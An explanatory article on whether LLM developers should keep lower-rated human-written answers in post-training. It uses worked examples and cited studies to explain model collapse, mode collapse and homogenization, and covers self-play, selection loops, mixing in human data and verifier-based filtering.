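# Keeping weaker human-written answers in training to prevent model collapse and homogenization

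## What choice arises when a model's answers outscore human ones?

A large language model assigns probabilities to text and produces answers by sampling from those probabilities. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word fragment across a huge body of documents, most of them from the internet. Later stages, called post-training, turn this text predictor into a model that answers questions. In post-training, developers have typically trained the model to reproduce human demonstrations, which are answers people write to sample prompts.

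This arrangement assumes that people write better answers than the model does. Once the model's answers get higher ratings than the human demonstrations, the developer has to decide what to do with the human text. Training the model to imitate lower-rated answers seems like it would make the model worse, but without them it learns mostly from its own outputs. Research has found that this can make a model's outputs less varied, remove rare content, and make them less representative of how often people say different things.

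### Demonstrations, preferences and self-play

The copying stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects pairs of a prompt x and a human answer y, and adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = −E[ log p_θ(y | x) ],

which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human answer. The loss reaches its minimum when the model's probabilities equal the human distribution, meaning the full spread of answers people would give to a prompt, with their frequencies. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial survey, show that this amounts to minimising a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Its value depends on the direction in which one takes it. In the direction that SFT uses, the divergence is infinite if people sometimes give an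 answer to which the model assigns zero probability, so in principle SFT penalises the loss of rare answers very heavily. In practice the signal is thin. As Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, observe, alignment datasets rarely contain several distinct answers to one prompt, and the model has to infer the spread from single samples.

Preference training instead uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which an annotator has marked one answer as preferred and the other as rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these pairs to train a reward model that scores individual answers, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Zeng and colleagues say that models trained with SFT alone usually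 do worse than models that go on to RLHF, partly because the reward leads the model to good answers beyond those in the demonstrations. This is one way a model comes to write better answers than the people who wrote its examples.

Developers can also produce preference pairs without an annotator. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, proposed a method, SPIN, that always labels the human answer "preferred" and the model's own sample "rejected". Each round starts with the current model p_t writing an answer y′ to every prompt in a set of demonstrations. A new model p_θ then trains to minimise

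E[ ℓ( λ log (p_θ(y | x) / p_t(y | x)) − λ log (p_θ(y′ | x) / p_t(y′ | x)) ) ], with ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)).

The loss falls as the new model, relative to the old one, assigns more probability to the human answer and less to the old model's answer. The constant λ controls how far the model can move in one round. The new model then replaces the old one and generates the next batch of rejected answers.

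The loop reaches a natural stopping point when the model's distribution equals the human one. Then y and y′ come from the same distribution, so the difference inside ℓ averages zero whatever p_θ is. Because ℓ is convex, the expected loss can't fall below ℓ(0), which the unchanged model already attains. Chen and colleagues also prove the converse: if the two distributions differ, then for a suitable λ, changing the model can still lower the loss. They acknowledge that a fixed target distribution of human-written answers limits how well the fine-tuned model can perform. Exceeding that limit, they write, would require a target that changes during training, which they leave to future work.

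In tests, SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on a public benchmark suite from 58.14 to 63.16, with smaller gains each round. However, the "human" answers came from UltraChat200k, a set of dialogues generated by OpenAI's models. The experiment therefore shows a small model approaching the output of a better model, and provides little evidence about what happens when people write the target answers. Later variants, including *SPACE* (2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026), change the loss to make training more stable.

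SPIN also depends on the model's initial quality. Chen and colleagues motivate the method by arguing that the reference answers are persistently better than the model's, and Zeng and colleagues call the fixed labels reasonable on the assumption that the expert data are of high quality. If the model's answer is rated higher, labelling the reference answer "preferred" contradicts the rating.

### What a score per answer leaves out

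In this debate, "lower quality" means only that the human answers get a lower average score from a judge, which may be a reward model, another language model or a human rater. The judge rates one answer at a time, so the score doesn't measure properties of the whole set, such as how varied the answers are, whether they cover rare cases, and whether each kind of answer appears about as often as it does among people.

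A model's answers can score higher than people's but contain fewer ideas, as a made-up example shows. Twenty people answer the prompt "Suggest a farewell present for a colleague who is retiring." Their answers score between 5 and 7 out of 10, with an average of 6, and contain fifteen ideas. Three people suggest a watch, three a garden voucher and two a photo album, while the other twelve each suggest something nobody else does. The model answers the same prompt twenty times. Its answers score between 7.2 and 7.8, with an average of 7.5, and contain only three ideas: the watch twelve times, the voucher five times and the album three times.

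Ranking all forty answers and keeping the best twenty removes every human answer and the twelve ideas found only in those answers. The average score rises from 6.75 for the whole pool to 7.5, and the ranking does not reflect the lost ideas. Pairwise comparison gives the same result, since the model's answer wins all 400 possible match-ups with a human answer.

A better judge would not help, because each answer's score depends only on the prompt and that answer, not on the rest of the set. Twenty copies of a single watch suggestion scoring 7.5 would have the same 7.5 average as the model's twenty answers, and so would twenty different presents scoring 7.5 each. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes this pattern in reinforcement learning, where the reward improves and each output scores well while diversity and coverage shrink. It adds that a language model acting as judge can partly reveal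 the problem if the developer asks it to assess diversity, but most standard RLHF training leaves out this step.

The model also gets the frequency of answers wrong. It suggested a watch in 60 per cent of its samples, while only 15 per cent of people did. SPIN would correct this, because its update lowers the probability of any answer the model gives more often than people do and raises the rest, regardless of how the judge scores them. Run to its stopping point, SPIN would restore the twelve lost ideas, but it would also lower the average score from 7.5 to the human average of 6, as it would for any model that already scores above that average.

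Variety isn't good in itself. If a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, at least fourteen of fifteen different answers are wrong. How often variety matters depends on what people ask. From a log of real chatbot conversations, Jiang and colleagues drew 26,070 queries that allow many valid answers and 8,817 that don't, a ratio of about three to one. This is only a rough indication, because GPT-4o did the sorting and the sample included only short English queries. Scores for individual answers are also less reliable on open-ended prompts. With 25 human raters per example, Jiang and colleagues found that reward models and language-model judges tracked human ratings less well where the raters disagreed with one another, even though the answers were of similar overall quality. Part of a gap like the one between 6 and 7.5 could therefore reflect whose preferences the judge has learned.

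### Three kinds of narrowing

Much of the argument for keeping human answers draws on research into lost variety, and that research mixes up at least three things.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a process that occurs over a chain of models, where each model's outputs enter the next one's training set. This arrangement is also called a self-consuming loop. Early in the process, the model loses information about improbable content, the tails of the distribution. Later, it settles on a distribution that has little in common with the original, often with much less variance.

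Mode collapse is the concentration of one model's answers on what *PRISM* (2026) calls "a small set of familiar semantic modes". A single stage of post-training can cause it, even without repeated rounds or self-generated training text. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to training objectives that put too much weight on a narrow set of preferred responses. According to the analyses that *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reviews, common post-training techniques reduce diversity across the output as a whole but improve problem solving.

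Homogenization, the loosest term, can mean that answers become alike within one model, across different models, or among the people who use them. Jiang and colleagues report the first two in chatbots and raise the third as a long-term worry about human thought. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) question this evidence, arguing that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, though some of it remains under a stricter comparison.

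The retirement-present example shows how mode collapse, homogenization and model collapse differ. A model that gives "watch" as its answer 60 per cent of the time has mode-collapsed. If a rival company's model also usually gives "watch", the two are homogenized as well. If the rival's model usually gives "fountain pen" instead, both have mode-collapsed but they are not homogenized. Two models that each offered all fifteen ideas in the same proportions would be homogenized without mode collapse. Identifying model collapse requires a comparison with earlier versions, so today's answers alone are not enough.

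Published papers often use the term "model collapse" loosely. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers on model collapse and counted eight definitions, one of which, the disappearance of real modes, is often called mode collapse. In one of their examples, the error of an image generator trained partly on its own pictures doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Another group looked at the same figure and concluded that collapse had been avoided, because the error had not grown without limit. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also finds that the field has no general definition.

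An experiment in which a small model degrades over several rounds of training on its own text is evidence about model collapse, but it doesn't show that a few thousand human demonstrations would stop a chatbot from recommending watches. Similar answers from rival models also don't show that the models trained on each other's outputs. Jiang and colleagues list this as only one possible cause, alongside shared data pipelines, and don't determine the cause.

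### The options, and the case for an anchor

A developer whose model outscores its demonstrations can do several things with them:

- Drop the human answers and train on model outputs alone, usually after selection, which means keeping only the outputs that a judge, a user or a verifier prefers.
- Keep them as the preferred half of each pair, as SPIN does, and accept the ceiling.
- Mix them in. Each round's training data then contains some fraction of human text, the human share, and the rest comes from the model.
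- Use them as a penalty. The model trains for a high score but pays for its distance from a reference distribution. In RLHF the reference is usually the model as it stood after SFT, so the demonstrations act at one remove.
- Give them another role, in which human text stays in the process without being the answer that the model learns to imitate.

An anchor is human-written data that a developer keeps in training, whatever its score, so that the model stays close to the human distribution. Defenders of anchors make three claims, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

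One reason to keep human-written answers is that they preserve variety. This is perhaps the easiest reason to get around, because human data is not the only source of variety. In their re-examination, Schaeffer and colleagues reliably got more diverse answers by changing the prompt, with no retraining.

Another reason to keep human answers is to preserve rare knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues hold that wherever the tails of a distribution matter, "one needs access to real human-produced data". Prompting is a weaker remedy here because it can't bring back a fact the model has lost. In their position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that catastrophic forecasts of model collapse are overstated and that such outcomes are readily avoidable, but they consider the threat to the tails real.

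The remaining claim is that a model needs a human reference distribution, a record of how often people give each answer. A developer can produce varied answers without this record, but needs it to match human frequencies. A model that chose evenly among the fifteen presents would offer as many ideas as the twenty people did, but it would suggest a watch about 7 per cent of the time instead of 15. It is less clear that the record must be in the training data, since human answers held back for measurement would also reveal drift from those frequencies.

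## Why does training on a model's own outputs lose rare content?

A model can lose rare content even if it starts out perfect and nobody filters its outputs. Any finite sample of its answers leaves some possible answers out, and the next model learns only from the sample.

Suppose a model has learned exactly how often the twenty people in the retirement example suggest each present. It suggests a watch 15 per cent of the time and each of the twelve one-off ideas 5 per cent of the time. The developer samples twenty answers and trains a new model on those alone. The sample misses any given one-off idea with probability 0.95^20, or 36 per cent, but it misses the watch only 4 per cent of the time. On average, it lacks 4.5 of the fifteen ideas. If the new model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, it gives the missing ideas zero probability. Its samples will never contain them, so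 later models trained only on those samples cannot learn them.

A sample of size M misses an item of frequency q with probability (1 − q)^M. A sample of 1,000 therefore has a 37 per cent chance of missing an item with a frequency of 0.1 per cent, even though it should contain one copy on average. A larger sample is less likely to miss any given item, but it can still miss rarer ones. A sample of a million also has a 37 per cent chance of missing a one-in-a-million item.

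An item's expected frequency in the next sample equals its current frequency, so this process does not favour common answers. However, an item can recover from a low frequency but not from zero. Shumailov and colleagues show that if each model learns only from its predecessor's samples, the chain of models must end up producing only one item. The chance that a given item is the one that remains equals its original frequency, so an item that starts at 0.1 per cent has a 99.9 per cent chance of eventually vanishing.

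### Rare items disappear long before variety does

"In the end" can be a very long time. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long an item lasts in this simple setting. If it appears c times in the original data, the probability that it still exists after k rounds is at least

1 − e^(−c/k).

An item's chance of surviving depends on the ratio of its copies to the number of training rounds. An item with ten copies has at least a 63 per cent chance of lasting ten rounds, and an item with a hundred copies has at least the same chance of lasting a hundred. Relatively frequent words and phrases may therefore take a very large number of rounds to disappear. The bounds on survival were derived for single words, but they also held for models of longer sequences in an experiment on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The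 experiment used n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences, and generated a million tokens (words or word fragments) each round.

Overall variety fades at a different speed. One way to measure variety is the chance that two random answers differ. Drawing two answers from the new model is like picking two entries at random from its training sample of M entries, allowing repeats. With probability 1/M, both picks are the same entry and the answers match. Otherwise, they are two independent answers from the old model, which differ as often as they did before. So each round multiplies the chance of a difference by 1 − 1/M on average. With 1,000 samples a round, that chance takes about 690 rounds to halve.

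The table compares the two speeds for M = 1,000. Its survival figures come from applying s → 1 − e^(−s) once per round, starting at s = 1. Suresh and colleagues use this recursion to derive their bound.

| Rounds | Chance that an item of frequency 0.1% survives | Chance that two answers differ, relative to the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 16% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 2% | 90.5% |

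After ten rounds, about five in six of the items this rare are gone, but the chance that two answers differ has dropped by only one per cent. A developer who tracked only that measure would probably see nothing wrong. The same thing happens on a small scale with the presents, where one round removes 30 per cent of the ideas on average but lowers the chance that two answers differ from 91.5 to 86.9 per cent.

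### Errors from the model and its training

The calculation so far assumes a model that copies frequencies exactly, so the only error left is what Shumailov and colleagues call statistical approximation error. They treat this error, which would vanish with infinitely many samples, as the primary source of collapse. They also name two secondary sources that would remain even then.

Functional expressivity error comes from the limits of what the model class can represent. If the real data form two separate bell curves and the model can only represent one, it will put probability in the empty gap between them, however much data it is trained on. On its own, this error occurs only in the first generation, because the next model is trained on data from a single bell curve, which it can represent. Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, such as the choice of training objective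 or biases in how gradient descent finds a solution. It could persist even with unlimited data and a model class that can represent anything.

These errors interact. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a more expressive model may counteract sampling noise, or may reproduce the noise more faithfully and pass it on. An overfitted model can also assign high probability to regions where it has seen no data, and samples from those regions then become training data for the next model.

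Unlike the frequency-copying model, real language models give every possible string some probability, and they can give a reasonable probability to a new sentence if it resembles sentences in their training data. An idea missing from one round's sample is therefore not strictly gone. This probably doesn't help all rare content equally, since a model can rebuild an unusual phrasing from familiar parts but can't recover the founding date of a small village when nothing else in the data implies it. Fine-tuning reduces the loss further, because the new model usually starts from parameters that already hold knowledge from earlier training. The formula (1 − q)^M is therefore best read as the chance that a round of training data contains no evidence for an item, which is not quite the chance that the model forgets it.

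### Low temperature speeds up the loss

Most generative models have a temperature setting T that makes their outputs more or less random. If the model has learned probabilities θ_i for its possible answers, sampling at temperature T produces answer i with probability

θ_i^(1/T) / Σ_j θ_j^(1/T).

At T = 1 the formula leaves the probabilities unchanged. Below 1 it shifts probability towards answers that are already common, and above 1 it makes the probabilities more even.

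Suppose 99 per cent of people give one answer to a prompt and 1 per cent give another. At temperature 0.7, a model that has learned these frequencies gives the rarer answer only 0.14 per cent of the time. If the next model learns these new frequencies and is also sampled at 0.7, the rarer answer appears about once in 12,000 samples, and after another round, about once in 660,000. The effect is much weaker when no answer dominates. If nine answers share the 99 per cent equally, the rare one falls to 0.36 per cent in the first round. If a hundred answers have 1 per cent each, temperature doesn't change their frequencies.

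A low temperature makes a finite sample more likely to miss rare answers. At T = 1, a sample of 1,000 outputs misses an answer that has a 1 per cent probability about once in 23,000 tries. If a dominant rival answer and a temperature of 0.7 reduce that probability to 0.14 per cent, the sample misses it about one time in four. Other common settings exclude unlikely tokens entirely. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling allows only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, a survey by Xie and Hu (2026), lists low temperature, small k and small p as choices that remove rare events from the next training set.

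Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, proved what happens if the loop runs indefinitely. In their model the original data stay in the training set, the developer keeps adding the model's own samples, and the model retrains after each addition. The outcome depends on the temperature:

- Below 1, most answers end up with almost no probability. If the model can fit its data perfectly, then from almost any starting point a single answer takes over.
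- Above 1, the model ends up producing some answers almost never and all the others about equally often. Turning up the randomness therefore spreads the answers out but loses the human frequencies.
- At exactly 1, the original distribution can survive. If the training errors don't push systematically in one direction, the probabilities drift by only a limited amount, and they drift less when the initial dataset is larger.

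The proof concerns the limit of infinitely many rounds and gives no rate, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much damage five rounds at temperature 0.7 would do. Because new samples are added to a growing dataset, each one moves the distribution less than the last, and the process is presumably much slower than in the example above, where each round's data replaced the old data. Marchi and colleagues also show that adding a small enough trickle of outside data doesn't change the result.

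### What language models did in the experiments

The best-known language-model test comes from a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, tiny even at the time, on WikiText-2. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next generation on this output, which formed a dataset of the same size. They continued for nine generations and repeated each experiment five times.

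The damage was measured by perplexity on real WikiText-2 test text. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34, meaning that it was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Later generations trained without any original data lost 20 to 28 points of that gain. When every generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, the degradation was minor.

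People usually have this result in mind when they say that a little human data prevents collapse, and it is encouraging. However, the runs with 10 per cent of the original data also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping that data. The experiment also tried only those two settings, so it can't show how much human data is necessary.

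Perplexity on test text is an average, so we can learn little about rare content from it alone. Shumailov and colleagues therefore used the first model, which was trained on real text, to score each generation's output. Later generations wrote more text that the first model considered very likely, which is consistent with losing the tails of the distribution. But they also wrote some text that the first model would practically never have produced. In one example, the ninth-generation model continues a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The distribution had become more concentrated on likely text while gaining a new tail of errors. Penalising repetition did not help and doubled perplexity compared with the original setup.

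The sampling mechanism accounts for less of this than the theory in the same paper might suggest, because the models didn't write their text by plain sampling. They used five-way beam search, which keeps track of the five most probable continuations and outputs the most probable one it finds. That is closer to sampling at a very low temperature than at T = 1. Beam search favours likely text at every generation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that preference from the loss due to finite samples.

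More recent work uses training setups closer to current practice. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues are developing collapsebench, a framework that automates the cycle of curating data, training and generating so that different groups can run comparable tests. They use it to study continual pretraining, in which a pre-trained model keeps learning to predict text. When synthetic text made up much of the data, accuracy dropped consistently over the rounds, and realistic curation of that text reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. This makes it less likely that collapse is peculiar to 125-million-parameter models. But accumulated errors could lower accuracy as easily as lost rare content could, so the result is better evidence that training on synthetic text harms models than that it does so by losing rare content.

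### Do these conditions occur in practice?

Schaeffer and colleagues think that most of the alarming results describe something nobody does. They mainly criticize studies of the replace regime, in which each model trains only on its predecessor's latest output. In practice, old human text remains available as new human and synthetic text is added. Training sets have also grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. *Collapse or Thrive* finds that test loss stays stable when data accumulate rather than being replaced, and worsens only slowly when each model trains on a fixed-size subset of the accumulated data.

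They also object to the timescale. They note that in the frequency-copying model, the expected number of rounds before only one item is left is proportional to D × H, where D is the number of samples per round and H is the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. They calculate that with around a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

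Schaeffer and colleagues extend their complaint about loose definitions to the mathematics. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each model is a bell curve fitted to samples from the last one, the variance shrinks to zero and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues split that distance into its parts and find that it grows because the mean drifts at random, not because variance is lost. They make a similar complaint about the OPT-125M experiment. In the preprint, perplexity rose at first and then fell to a plateau 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. They believe this result shows no collapse under several of the definitions in use, including the disappearance of tails.

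These objections count for more against forecasts of total collapse than against the loss of rare content.

The timescale argument is about when only one item is left, but rare items disappear much sooner. An item expected to appear once in a round's sample has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from the first round, whether the sample contains a thousand answers or a quadrillion. Schaeffer and colleagues take the threat to rare content seriously but can't say how much models will lose or how quickly.

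The results on accumulating data leave a similar gap because they concern test loss, which averages over all text and can stay flat while performance on rare text gets worse. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no work connecting the other definitions of collapse to how data accumulate over time. Keeping the original data stops a rare item's count from reaching zero, but the item's share of the training set still shrinks as synthetic text is added.

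The bell-curve result also partly holds. Suresh and colleagues prove that the mean in any single chain of models eventually settles at a finite value, even though the average distance over many hypothetical chains grows without limit. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single chain matters more, because nobody can afford to train many chains and average the results. In a single chain, the distance does not grow without limit, but the variance still shrinks to zero.

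Finally, the critique is about pre-training on web-scale data, while a developer deciding how to use human demonstrations works with much less data. Suppose post-training uses four sampled answers per prompt. An answer that 10 per cent of people would give has a 66 per cent chance of appearing in none of them. The model also learns from similar prompts and retains much of its earlier training, so one round won't remove two thirds of such answers from what it can produce. But for most prompts, the new data would not include the answer.

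## Does training only on the best outputs prevent the loss?

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes, and if they keep only the good outputs, errors are much less likely to pass from one model to the next. Any competent judge would have rejected the passage about jackrabbits with coloured tails, for example. This protection is the best argument for dropping human demonstrations. Once a model's answers score higher than people's, the developer can generate many answers per prompt, keep the highest-rated ones, retrain and repeat.

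Training only on the best outputs does raise scores. But selection systematically removes answers, including common ones that the judge rates only slightly below the alternatives, whereas random sampling loses rare answers by chance.

### Where repeated selection leads

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what such a loop does in the long run in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They were considering image services such as Midjourney, which offers users four pictures for each prompt. The user picks one to enlarge, and JourneyDB, a public dataset of Midjourney pictures, contains only the enlarged ones. A generator trained on JourneyDB therefore learns from users' choices, even if its developer didn't intend to train it on preferences.

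In each round of their model, the current generator p_t produces K samples x_1, …, x_K. A user picks sample x_k with probability

e^(r(x_k)) / Σ_j e^(r(x_j)),

where r is a reward, such as a judge score. The next generator learns the distribution of the picks exactly. When K is large, this gives

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · e^(r(x)) / E[e^r],

where E averages over the current generator's outputs. The quantity e^r acts as a selection weight, so answers with an above-average weight become more common and the rest become rarer. The theory assumes unlimited samples and a model that can represent any distribution, so nothing disappears through sampling here. All the loss comes from the judge's preferences.

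Small differences in score compound over rounds of training. Suppose a model suggests a watch four times as often as a photo album, the judge gives the watch 7.6 and the album 7.4, and these scores serve directly as r. Each round multiplies the ratio of watches to albums by e^0.2, or about 1.22. After ten rounds the model suggests a watch about 30 times as often as an album, and after fifty rounds about 88,000 times as often.

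Choosing from fewer candidate answers (a smaller K) makes selection gentler, because an answer can become at most K times as likely in one round. If two answers are equally common and one has half the selection weight of the other, one round of choosing between two candidates (K = 2) lowers the frequency of the lower-weighted answer from 50 to 42 per cent. With a very large K, its frequency falls to 33 per cent.

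Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average selection weight rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var[e^r] / e^(r*),

where r* is the highest reward that the first model can reach. Improvement is therefore fastest when the answers differ most in selection weight, and the loop uses up those differences as it goes. In the limit the variance falls to zero and the model gives only answers with reward r*. If several answers tie exactly at the top, they survive in the proportions in which the first model gave them, since selection depends only on the reward. The proof requires the first model to give these top answers some probability.

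Standard post-training leads to a similar outcome. After t rounds of selection with a large K, the probability of an answer is proportional to p_0(x) · e^(t·r(x)). Reward training with a KL penalty towards the starting model makes it proportional to p_0(x) · e^(r(x)/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. The two formulas match when β = 1/t, so ten rounds of selection have the same effect as reward training with a penalty weight of 0.1, and a hundred rounds correspond to 0.01. Each extra round of filtering and fine-tuning is therefore equivalent to weakening the penalty, even if the developer never uses reward training.

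The same formula applies when the model scores its own answers. If r is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to an answer, one round of selection squares all the probabilities and rescales them, which is equivalent to sampling at temperature 0.5.

### Adding human answers back

Ferbach and colleagues also analyse a loop in which the developer adds human data in every round. With a human share h, the new model learns

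p_{t+1}(x) = h · p_human(x) + (1 − h) · s_t(x),

where s_t is the distribution of the selected outputs. They describe the mix by λ, the ratio of synthetic to human data, so h = 1/(1 + λ). If the first model matches the human distribution, the average selection weight stays above the human average in every later round, as long as the judge doesn't give all answers the same reward. The KL divergence of the model from the human data, D(p_t ‖ p_human), stays at or below

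−log(1 − λ(K − 1)), provided that λ < 1/(K − 1).

The condition on the human share is h > (K − 1)/K, so the guarantee requires more human data when selection is harsher. The human share must exceed half when users choose between two outputs, three quarters when they choose among four, and 95 per cent when they choose among twenty. When users choose between two outputs and the human share is 75 per cent, the bound is 0.41, and no answer can become more than 1.5 times as common as it is among people.

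The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as an example with two types of answer shows. The judge gives type B half the selection weight of type A, and K is so large that no human share short of 100 per cent meets the condition. If people write type B with frequency q and the model currently writes it with frequency b, the next model's frequency is

h·q + (1 − h) · b/(2 − b).

The table follows type B over ten rounds, starting from a model that matches the human frequencies.

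| Rounds | People write B 50% of the time, h = 0 | Same, h = 1/2 | People write B 2% of the time, h = 0 | Same, h = 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | 42% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 38% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 3% | 36% | 0.06% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 36% | 0.002% | 1.3% |

Without human data, the odds of type B halve every round. When half the data are human, type B settles at about 36 per cent in the first case and 1.3 per cent in the second.

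The decline stops because a fraction h of every training set follows the human frequencies regardless of the judge. Each answer therefore keeps at least h times its human frequency. In the retirement example, a human share of one half would keep each of the twelve one-off ideas at 2.5 per cent or more, even if the judge never chose them. This assumes there is enough human data to contain the rare answers.

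For rare content, that floor is more useful than the bound on KL divergence. If a model drops an answer that people give 2 per cent of the time and rescales the rest, D(p_t ‖ p_human) is 0.02, well inside a limit of 0.41, because the divergence in this direction mainly penalises answers the model gives too often.

Keeping human answers in training also limits how much selection can improve the model's output. In the first case above, the average selection weight is 0.75 for human answers, taking type A's weight as 1. Pure selection eventually raises the average to 1, while the half-human mix raises it only to 0.82, achieving 28 per cent of the possible gain. A smaller human share would allow more of that gain but preserve less of the rare types. At h = 10 per cent, a rare type with half the selection weight keeps about 18 per cent of its human frequency.

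The theorems also don't require human-written reference data. Ferbach and colleagues note that samples from the first model stabilise the loop too. But these samples keep later models close to the first one, without restoring anything it had already lost.

### What happened with image generators

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They started with a generator trained on 50,000 real pictures. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 new pictures, the selection step kept 2,500, and they retrained the generator on those. The reward came from a separate classifier with 92 per cent accuracy.

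When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the output predictably collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. A second experiment, closer to the developer's problem, used the classifier's confidence in its most likely class as the reward, so no class was favoured on purpose. The class proportions still grew increasingly unequal, because the classifier tends to be more confident about some classes than others.

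In this second experiment, individual pictures held up or improved, but the collection became less representative. Precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that look like real ones, went up. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the whole set of generated pictures with the real set and is better when lower, got much worse. Ferbach and colleagues attribute this mostly to the unequal class proportions.

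A third run mixed real and selected pictures with λ = 1/2, a real share of two thirds. The classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose before levelling off. If each selected picture was chosen from twenty, as seems likely from the numbers, the theorem's guarantee would require a real share above 95 per cent, so real data probably helps well below that level. The loop also stayed stable in simpler tests on artificial points, with choices between pairs and a real share of exactly one half, just short of the theorem's condition.

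These experiments are small, and most of the plots show a single run, although three repeats of the confidence experiment gave similar results. They also provide little evidence about rare content, because none of the ten classes was rare at the start. A mix that keeps the classes balanced could still lose rare examples within a class, such as an unusual kind of aeroplane.

### Judges who disagree and scores that are slightly wrong

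So far every user has had the same reward function. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, added random variation in taste. A candidate's reward becomes r(x) + ε(x), where the noise ε changes from one judgement to the next. Without reference data, the loop still converges to the top answers, even though different judges would choose different ones. The top answers are now those with the highest average selection weight, E[e^(r+ε)].

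I would not read this as proof that disagreement never helps, because the result depends on how the noise works.

Zhao and colleagues draw it independently for each candidate, so no judge has a consistent taste across the options in a single comparison. The result would be different if the judges formed two camps with stable tastes, where half gave type B half the weight of type A and the other half did the reverse. Under the large-K formula, applied to each camp separately, type B's share would grow whenever it was below 50 per cent of the outputs and shrink whenever it was above, so both types would survive without any human-written text. A developer who trains on the separate choices of many people may therefore keep some variety that a single reward model, fitted to their pooled ratings, would remove.

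The result then depends on who judges the outputs. Ferbach and colleagues cite a warning in the documentation for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a set of rated AI images, that its raters came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

Zhao and colleagues also studied small errors in the reward. Without reference data, if some answers score just below the top, a tiny change in the scores can make the loop end on a completely different set of answers. If a model's only options are the watch at 7.6 and the album at 7.4, it ends up suggesting only watches. Lowering the watch's score by 0.2 and raising the album's by the same amount makes it end up suggesting only albums. Few judges are accurate enough for a developer to trust such an outcome.

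Reference data limits the damage. If h > (K − 1)/K, the loop converges to a single distribution, and reward errors of at most η change the probability of any set of answers by at most

ηρ / (4(1 − ρ)), where ρ = K(1 − h).

With pairs, a human share of 75 per cent and errors of up to 0.2, this comes to 5 percentage points, no matter how many rounds the developer runs.

Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the loop converges when the number of candidates, K, is finite and the human share is below their threshold. With infinitely many candidates, any positive human share is enough for convergence, provided the top answers have nonzero probability in the reference data and the rewards meet mild conditions. It would be strange if a thousand candidates required 99.9 per cent human data while infinitely many required almost none, so the threshold for finite K may well come from the method of proof.

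### The case for verification

Other researchers argue that a developer can do without the human-written answers if the judge brings in reliable information from outside the model. Such a judge, often called a verifier, might run a program against tests or compare a result with a known solution.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) put this most strongly in *Beyond Model Collapse*, with the slogan "verification is all you need". They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 symmetric matrices, a problem with one right answer. With an error of 1 per cent allowed, the model's default answer was right for 20.2 per cent of matrices. When it kept 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was right for 60.4 per cent. But when the model chose among the 50 by its own probabilities, it was right only 19.2 per cent of the time. The model produced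 many more right answers than it could identify, so a verifier could improve on its choices.

Their theory explains why even a poor verifier can help. Suppose a fraction p of the synthetic labels in a yes-or-no classification task are wrong, and the verifier keeps right labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. After filtering, right labels outnumber wrong ones if (1 − p)φ > pψ, which is the same as

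p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

With unlimited data, a classifier learns the best possible rule if the share of wrong labels is below this limit, and the exact opposite rule if it is above. The limit is 50 per cent with no filtering. A verifier that keeps 80 per cent of right labels and 20 per cent of wrong ones raises it to 80 per cent.

This works because the majority outvotes the minority, which removes errors when each question has one right answer. On a prompt with many good answers, the same process would remove good but uncommon ones, such as the photo album.

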